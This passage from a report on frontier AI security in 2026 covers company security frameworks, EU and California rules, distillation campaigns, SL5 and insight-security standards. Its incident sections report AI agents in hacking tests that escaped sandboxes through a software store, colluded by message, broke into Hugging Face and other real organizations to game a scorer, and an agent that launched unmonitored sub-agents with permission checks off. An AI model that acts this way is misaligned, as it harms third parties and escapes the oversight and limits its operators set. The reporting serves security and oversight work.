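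Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted policies like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, makes the most direct use of RAND's scale. According to an analysis titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version sets a higher standard, "Security Level 2+", for models that people could misuse. This is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. As written, it covers some of the people whom Anthropic's footnote left out. The same analysis criticizes the framework for relying on Google DeepMind's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

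The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on LessWrong, explains that a High rating in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI that improves AI requires security controls. In the last area, a model counts as High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI chooses the controls and doesn't tie them to a RAND level. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

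| Company and version | What a model can do | Security the company sets itself | RAND level named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help novices make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace rare weapons experts, or automate AI research | ASL-3 or better for weapons; research and monitoring projects for automated research | SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
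| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Cross a threshold for misuse | Security Level 2+ | SL2, with additions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reach High in any of three areas | OpenAI's own security controls | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reach Critical | Safeguards during development, not yet specified | None |

OpenAI had to deal with the last row sooner than it may have expected. In August 2026, as its models reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The pause was meant to give OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards and prepare a new version of the framework. OpenAI also said it would recommend security controls to the outside organizations that test its model Astra, because weak security at any place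 where people can use the model freely would put it at risk.

This is a rare public case of a company slowing down at a threshold in its own policy. It is also an argument for deciding on safeguards in advance, because a company that waits until a model is Critical has to design them after the model exists, when every week of delay is expensive.

### The European Union's code of practice

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It doesn't define "adequate", but developers can show they comply by following the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission.

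Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirement and show in some other way that it does.

A March 2025 draft of the Code asked signatories to meet at least the SL3 goal on RAND's scale. METR (formerly ARC Evals) included the same minimum in its model policy, the *Safety and Security Framework*. The final Code has no such minimum. Instead, each company sets a "security goal" that states which attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The company must then put suitable measures in place. The Code lists examples, such as a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, staff screening, and tests by outside specialists, but a company may substitute other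 measures that achieve the same purpose.

This gives companies more freedom than the draft did, but it still requires them to name an attacker and to consider insiders. The Code also exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

The requirements may also rise over time. METR notes in the November 2025 version of its model policy that signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice". If one developer reached SL4, officials could ask the others why they had not, though nobody knows yet how hard they would press.

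Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, which checks compliance. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026 by demanding documents, evaluating models and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

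### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main security requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by outsiders or their own staff.

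The law does not require a particular level of security, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak plan. But the developer must follow the plan it publishes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Before the law, a company that broke such a promise risked only its reputation.

Companies have responded by writing separate documents for the law. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices match the rules in California and the EU. It has a chapter on managing security risks, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's policy and includes practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework apart from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies have a legitimate reason to separate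 these documents, because the laws cover some subjects that the voluntary policies don't. The separation also means that courts may not enforce the most ambitious promises.

SB 53 is weak on the theft of model weights because it requires developers to report a theft only if somebody dies or is hurt as a result. Such a theft counts as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and used it quietly for years, this clause would not require the developer to tell anyone. It would not have covered the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI either.

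In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would close this gap. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes malicious changes to a covered model's weights and any unauthorized removal of them, whether or not the removal causes harm. An official who received reports of these incidents from every company could see a pattern of attacks that no single company could.

### Federal measures

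The US government came closest to directly regulating model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department issued an export rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

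Since then, federal action has mostly consisted of advice and conditions on the government's own purchases. In April 2024 the NSA and allied agencies had published voluntary guidance advising organizations that run AI systems to keep weights in a tightly restricted part of the network. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with developers against hackers and insider threats, but required nothing of the developers.

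Congress went further for military suppliers in the defence authorization act for 2026. It told the Pentagon to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, covering model weights, insiders and suppliers, and to build the framework into its contracts. Anthropic had proposed something similar in 2023. A purchasing rule can be powerful because the customer can demand evidence of compliance. But it doesn't bind a company willing to lose the contract, and it may not cover models the company keeps for its own use.

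None of these measures set a general standard for protecting weights. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that discussions of AI safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

### Who can test a promise

A security promise can in principle be tested if it names an attacker. The phrase "appropriately secure", used in the 2023 White House commitments, is too vague to test. If a company says it can stop organized criminals, a hired team with a criminal gang's budget can test that claim by trying to steal the weights. Anthropic says it hires such teams and has had outside audits, but it doesn't publish the results in enough detail for anyone else to judge. It also holds certificates such as ISO 27001, which mainly show that a company manages security systematically.

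The formal outside checks on Anthropic are narrow. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether the procedures worked. The policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge it. The trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review.

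Employees might be better placed to check, since anyone on the technical staff can ask how they would steal the weights themselves. The 2025 footnote made this test less useful, because an employee who finds a way may belong to a group the promise excludes. In July 2026 Anthropic also stopped requiring that all regular staff see its full risk reports, and now requires that at least 200 people do. It said some information was too sensitive to share with everyone in a growing company. RAND would probably approve of limiting access, but fewer people can now notice if the company misjudges its own security.

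Outside testers face the same difficulty. They need to see everything but can publish little, because a detailed account of how they got in would help thieves. The public must therefore trust the testers, who need the skill to attack a frontier developer and enough independence to report a failure. Anthropic has said it will place independent evaluators inside the company with deeper access than outside testers usually get. It set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support this, including who should pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

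## Copying through the interface and break-ins by models, 2026

The security levels in company policies and the duties in the new laws mostly concern people who want to copy a model's weights. Two developments in 2026 fell largely outside that concern. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by asking them questions, which requires no access to the weights. During tests of their hacking ability, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet and broke into the systems of real organizations.

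### How a model learns from another model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. To copy a teacher's skill at programming, a developer sends it many programming problems, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. If the teacher gives the next token v a probability T(v) and the student gives it S(v), the student's average error is −Σ T(v) log S(v), summed over all possible tokens. That error is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A customer sees only the tokens sampled from the teacher, but over enough answers the student's average error on those tokens approaches the same value.

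Much distillation is legitimate. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Senate in April that major AI companies routinely distil their own largest models. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. Academics also distil companies' models for research.

A student model learns to imitate its teacher's behavior on the kinds of question in its training data. It doesn't get the teacher's weights, and its architecture may be different. It can miss skills that the questions didn't cover, and a small student may not have the capacity for all of a large teacher's skills. The student's developer also needs a decent model to start from and the chips to retrain it, whereas someone with stolen weights needs only the chips to run them.

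Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation is unlikely to preserve a model's safeguards, and a developer who wants a useful copy has little reason to include the original's refusals. But a customer can collect only the answers that the model's filters let through. If the filters work, it is hard to distil the model's help with biological weapons, whereas a thief who has the weights can train the refusals away. Distillation is therefore a bigger threat to a company's lead than to its protections against terrorists.

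In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens of four characters each, they would total 64 gigabytes, or about five days of ChatGPT's answers at the rate Nevo estimated in 2024. At $15 per million tokens, they would cost $240,000. The length and price are assumptions, but even ten times that cost would be small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model. RAND had included this kind of copying, called distillation, in its list of attack methods, but securing the stored weights does little to prevent it, because the copying uses the answers the company sells.

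### The September warning

OpenAI and Google also published evidence of such campaigns in February, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, in which the think tank IAPS argues for government intervention. Google described one campaign that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based groups of running "industrial-scale campaigns" through proxy accounts and using jailbreaks to obtain protected information. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

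On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies thought this gave the companies skills in reasoning, coding and working as agents without the full cost of developing them. They also said the Chinese government was likely aware of the extraction, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

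In the advisory, the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Broadly, the companies spread their requests over many accounts and platforms so that no single account stood out.

Large campaigns quite likely took place, because AI companies can see suspicious requests in their own logs. It is harder for outsiders to check who was behind each campaign, and an analyst quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* had asked whether the April claims were substantiated. It is also impossible to tell from the number of requests how much of a Chinese model's ability came from them. The agencies treated distillation as central to the Chinese companies' strategy, but these companies also do their own research.

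The agencies called for a coordinated defence, which seems necessary given the figures from February. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which many ordinary business customers would exceed. A company therefore has to notice that thousands of accounts belong together, and it can't do that alone if some of them are with a competitor or a cloud reseller. It could also reveal less in each answer, for instance by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, but honest customers use that reasoning to check the model's work.

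The White House had promised in April to share information about attacks and help companies coordinate. Lawfare found these measures underwhelming. An article in Just Security argued that technical defences would not deter Chinese companies and that the government should impose sanctions on them. Sanctions may well do more, but they require the government to be at least confident of who was responsible. None of these measures resembles the locks and access rules that security specialists had designed for weights.

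### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that an intruder had got into part of its systems. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own models.

OpenAI had been using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to measure how well several models could hack. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards it gives its customers' versions. Each agent (a copy of a model that can run programs and work unattended) was supposed to be alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

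The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They could fetch software packages from a store that OpenAI ran internally, and the store could reach the internet. Agents found zero-days in the store and used the store to get online and to leave one another messages.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, but found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

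The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Many already had the secret text that each exercise asked them to find, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got it, which it did not do. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more weight on their search for solutions.

#### What failed

The sandboxes depended on a shared service that was connected to the internet, and many of them used the same login for it. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

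OpenAI staff had also seen warning signs. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged activity inside the research network, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that an intruder had taken full control of the software store. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the agents' messages or understand what they meant.

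OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked down the responsible models' weights, stopped all use of the main one on 25 July, and moved the copies into restricted storage. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that every security goal needs several independent controls because agents will find the one that is misconfigured, which is close to RAND's argument for independent layers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but drew a different lesson. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him as saying that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety.

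The attack also makes RAND's classes of attacker harder to use. The classes depend partly on an attacker's people, money and time, but in this attack agents with no human direction found zero-days in two companies' systems within a few weeks. The agents used a lot of expensive computing power, so a hobbyist could not have done the same that month. But OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents in this way, and a company prepared only for a criminal gang's skills may then face skills closer to a state's.

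### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have got online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases of Claude breaking into real organizations' systems. The two victims Anthropic had been able to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, and then searched about 481 million records without finding another as serious.

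All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular, whose chief executive had co-written RAND's study. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. This was a rather basic mistake for security experts to make, and it meant that no model had to break out of anything to get online.

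| Model | What it attacked | What it did when signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organizations, after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognized that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, and then a security company's database | Wrote that it was still in a simulation and carried on |
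| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed what Anthropic told them. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the attack and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, and admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's account of its beliefs.

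Even the good behaviour in the table may have been luck, because the internal model usually kept attacking when researchers reran it from earlier points. Newer models did better in a simulation of the exercise, taking a severely harmful action in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Nobody knows how well such simulations predict behaviour on the real internet.

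The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

### A problem for two professions

The agents on ExploitGym illustrate Yudkowsky's point that a strong enough search can defeat a design without any hostile attacker. They were trying to pass a test, and training had rewarded some of their behavior. OpenAI found that probing of forbidden systems had become more common during one of the training runs for the model most involved.

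Better isolation would probably have prevented all of these break-ins except the British one, where the internet access was intentional, but it would not have changed what the models would do given the chance. Alignment researchers alone could not have fixed the flaws in OpenAI's software store. OpenAI admitted that such behaviour by models doesn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incident, and it is writing rules on which teams must respond and who may stop a test. Its investigators included the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

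Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names three risks together: people stealing weights, the company's own models hacking their way out, and attackers using models to break in. Some measures help with all three. Since April, Anthropic has cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

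Neither company reported that a model had copied its own weights. But on 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. A lab that protects its weights only against human intruders would be poorly prepared for a model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside system.

### How far a model resembles an insider

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposed in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies treat frontier models as insider risks. He argued that, even without malice, any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He recommended that companies give each model an identity, limit its privileges, log what it does, and keep the controls outside the model, where it can't change them.

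In the Hugging Face case, the agents began with a legitimate login, as an employee would. If each had had its own login with access to only the packages it needed, they would have had fewer ways to communicate, and investigators could have traced them more easily. Insider programmes ordinarily apply these rules to human staff, but OpenAI had not applied them to its agents.

The comparison with employees is weaker at scale. Nevo's calculation about fifty trustworthy employees treated each as independent, but copies of one model share the same weights and much the same faults, and a company may run a hundred thousand of them. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate would be excellent for a human workforce, but the break-ins still had real victims. Copies are also poor substitutes for the second person in two-party control. At OpenAI,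 one agent paused because the attack seemed unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent gave it permission.

Nobody can restart an employee from the moment before a theft and change one fact to see what happens, but Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and also examined the model's internal activity. The results were useful, but the internal evidence only weakly suggested that the model's statements differed from what was going on inside it. Nadella also points out that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular weights the way engineers can trace a program's behaviour to a line of code.

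Companies also have to screen models differently from employees. A model has no debts or relatives to ask about, so the company tests it instead, and can repeat the tests thousands of times. However, Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious, because none had included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. A company that finds a fault can retrain the model and improve every later copy, which no employer can do with its staff.

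The threat of punishment probably restrains an AI agent less than an employee, who may hold back for fear of prison or the loss of a career. The nearest equivalent for an agent on ExploitGym was a failed test, and METR found that some agents risked failing their own exercise to get information for the group. Training can penalize bad behaviour, but it works by changing the model, whereas deterrence gives a person a reason not to act on their wishes without changing those wishes. Training can also reward the wrong behaviour if the scoring is faulty.

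False alarms are much easier to tolerate with models than with employees, because pausing a model by mistake only delays some research. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause its agents' work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Nadella also wants an emergency brake, one of seven rules described in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). The rule is sensible, but it only works if somebody is willing to use the brake. OpenAI's staff could have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but judged that they didn't need to.

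## Defence against the strongest states, and where companies stand, 2026

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, the level meant to resist the few operations that the strongest states care about most. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote a first draft of how to reach it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026), for the Security Level 5 Task Force. The task force, a nonprofit that started work in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It expects them to have the buildings, chips and vetted staff ready so that they can switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding they need to, but not to operate at SL5 all the time.

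Security professionals did much of the work. The contributors include Jason Clinton of Anthropic; OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey; former security chiefs Vijay Bolina of Google DeepMind and Phil Venables of Google Cloud; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The contributors don't necessarily agree with everything in the draft. The technical side of this project has about a hundred people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators, whereas in 2018 Open Philanthropy could not hire one security expert.

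### Starting with what takes years

The draft begins with measures that a company would have to plan years ahead and leaves most others for later versions. Nobody can quickly shield a finished data centre against radio leaks or add a security feature to an existing chip. Chip makers take years to develop such features, so an AI company has to ask for them while the next chip is still being designed.

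The draft is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many high-security organizations already follow that catalogue, so they can see just what SL5 would change. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, a demanding Pentagon baseline that already contains many of the other controls SL5 needs. A company that did everything in the March draft would still fall short of SL5, because the draft doesn't include those controls.

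Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research. They argue that such a company's model is worth more for the research it does internally than for what customers pay to use it. The model most worth protecting may therefore have no customers, which would partly avoid the problem that an isolated network can't serve them.

The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI may be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. On either forecast, such a model could exist before the first SL5 data centre does.

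The draft also covers more than RAND's scale did. It extends protection to research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the model's answers, which a rival could use for distillation. It is meant to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft.

### Inside an SL5 data centre

A company would have one network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the outside world, though it can link several buildings, including an office in San Francisco. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the only machines that handle the protected models' weights directly. Nothing runs in an enclave until the company has tested it and signed it cryptographically, and nobody may write code there interactively. In the rest of the outer network, people and models can run code nobody has fully reviewed, as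 long as it stays in a confined environment.

This suits automated research better than it suits some safety research. A model that designs its own experiments can run them in the looser network, but interpretability work needs direct access to the weights, so it has to happen in an enclave. A researcher who sees something odd inside a model would have to write new code elsewhere, wait for it to be tested and signed, run it, and repeat this for each new idea.

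Each enclave must be in a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Transfers too large for that limit have to travel on encrypted drives. A van that delivers 200 terabytes in an hour moves about 440 gigabits per second, but the data arrives all at once and an hour late, while chips that train one model together normally exchange results many times an hour. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that separate sites might train by reinforcement learning and synchronize once a day by courier. They admit that training one model across several sites may prove infeasible under this rule.

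The draft calls for two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on the links between buildings, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It leaves open whether even this would protect long-distance links against a state.

The buildings would follow the US government's construction rules for rooms where officials handle sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling would form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding would stop radio signals from getting out, and separate power equipment would prevent anyone from learning what the machines are doing from their electricity use. Wireless devices would be banned. People would enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody could slip in behind a colleague. At least two people with the highest clearance would always have to be present and escort everyone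 else. Escorting repair workers would be a constant burden, because the building would be full of hardware that breaks.

The chips would have to keep a model secret even if an attacker controlled the computer around them or opened them up. Current chips don't do this. Nvidia's Blackwell generation relies on a protected area in the computer's main processor for part of its security, and chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several operations that the company has individually approved into a sequence that leaks the weights. The draft describes two possible remedies. A chip could check the order of operations as well as the operations themselves, as one research design does, or the company could allow only a few large programs that it has checked in every combination.

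The draft sets up five tiers of trust for staff, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each successive tier. Thiergart and colleagues think this is as close as a private company can get to a government security clearance, but aren't sure it is close enough. A company may need classified contracts, information from intelligence agencies, or new legal powers.

The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it for hidden attacks, such as training text that teaches a model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. Nobody knows how to meet this requirement fully. The draft says the best available screening isn't good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so it also requires companies to pay for research.

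It also treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat but leaves specific measures to a later version, a notable gap after the break-ins of July 2026. The isolation would still have helped, because an SL5 network would have no online software store like the one OpenAI's agents used.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

On 20 July 2026 RAND extended its scale to algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Sella Nevo, who led the study of weights, is a co-author.

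A company can keep its weights off laptops, which RAND asks for as early as SL2, but it can't easily do the same with insights, because they are in code, chat messages, slides and people's heads. Some take only a few sentences to explain. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume its best ideas will be hard to steal. Outsiders can also sometimes work out a method from how a finished product behaves.

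A thief who learns a training method can apply it to every model they build from then on, if they have the chips, data and engineers. Stolen weights are usable at once but provide only one model. The report's example of a training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned of it early could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others published this method, so rivals could learn it without stealing it.

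The report lists 44 ways to obtain insights. Six are new, and most of those exist because people can see, hear or remember an insight. A spy might read a screen over someone's shoulder, watch an office from outside, or get an employee talking at a conference. The list also includes former employees. The experts thought that even amateurs could succeed with several of the 44, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

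Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs), which build on the levels for weights and correspond to the same five classes of attacker. A company could choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its insights. The main additions are:

| Level | Who may know what | Devices and rooms | What changes for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal limits | Software that watches key computers for intruders | Very little |
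| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Encrypted disks and messages | Security training, and set procedures for people who leave |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, each with its own confidentiality agreement | No personal devices or removable drives for AI research | Screening for new staff, spot checks, and software that looks for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Soundproof rooms and radio shielding | Travel rules, compulsory holidays, and a duty to report relationships |
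| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one top compartment | Isolated buildings, and separate suppliers for each compartment | No remote work on insights, restricted travel, and living quarters on site |

ISL4 includes compulsory holidays because someone hiding something often has to be at work to keep it hidden. It also includes deliberate misinformation, such as giving each suspect a slightly different false detail to see which version leaks.

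Compartments are the core of the scheme, and they limit the size of a leak more than its likelihood. Suppose 400 people know all of a company's methods and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 33 per cent, and the leaker can give away everything. If the company divides its methods among ten groups of 40, the chance of a leak stays the same, but a single leaker can give away only a tenth of the methods.

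The division is hard to maintain in research, where people often get ideas by combining work from several areas. AI tools make it harder, because a coding assistant that can read all of a company's code might inadvertently reveal a method from one compartment to an engineer in another.

The experts disagreed most about physical security, and their backgrounds seem to explain much of the disagreement. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproof rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that it was needed and would be very expensive. They differed over whether a particular company's secrets were worth the expense, a judgment RAND left to the companies.

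### The December ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

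RAND assessed Anthropic from outside, so its rating could be too low because it missed defences that Anthropic keeps secret, or too high because it missed the "exceptions and bypasses" that Anthropic admitted in 2025 it still had to reduce. The rating does fit Anthropic's own policy. ASL-3 does not require protection against the best-placed insiders, so a company that met it exactly could well be just below SL3.

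Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. She said this was far below what they would need against a capable state such as China. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser whom RAND had thanked in 2024, thought the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match what they say about the risks of AI. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require them to.

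Both criticisms hold whether the companies are slightly above or slightly below SL3, because SL3 is not designed to stop even a routine operation by a capable state. Earlier estimates were similar. Jeffrey Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most companies were between SL2 and SL3. Earlier in 2026, attacksurfaceai's newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. These include Anthropic's rule that only approved programs may run and its limit on outgoing data, although Anthropic enforces that limit in the network and SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware.

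If these estimates are right, the leading companies have risen less than one level in almost three years. Even holding the same level took a lot of work, because they have far more staff, data centres and customers to protect than they had in 2024. Attackers have also improved. According to attacksurfaceai, the average time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Security teams that used to have months to install a fix may now have less than a day.

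Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian company, gave a small demonstration of this in September 2026 when they broke into OpenAI's systems with the help of an Anthropic model, according to *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, which companies use to learn of flaws before criminals find them. Getting into a company is only one step towards its weights. Still, three people are far fewer than the ten experienced professionals in RAND's description of the attackers that SL3 should stop.

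### What Anthropic says about itself

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August, covers February to July 2026 and has an appendix on weight security. Sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-days, are still "out of scope", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic conceded that no frontier developer could currently stop them, and said it was investing heavily to reach that standard.

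It expects protecting weights to get harder, for three reasons. Companies are renting computing power from more providers, some of which have weaker security than others. Models are improving faster than defences, and so are the attackers who use them. Finally, as Anthropic checks customers more carefully and makes distillation more difficult, people who want its models without the safeguards have more reason to steal the weights.

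The appendix names ten controls. Most appear in RAND's list or Anthropic's 2025 announcement, but staff with privileged cloud accounts also have to prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version, and readers can't tell which six. This is a reasonable way to avoid helping thieves, but it means readers can't judge how serious the weaknesses in those controls are.

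The report also describes weaknesses in practice. In one case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. Anthropic found out only because one deleted many of other people's jobs. The company thinks the deletion was an accident but has no record to confirm this. An agent that had copied files instead of deleting jobs might have gone unnoticed.

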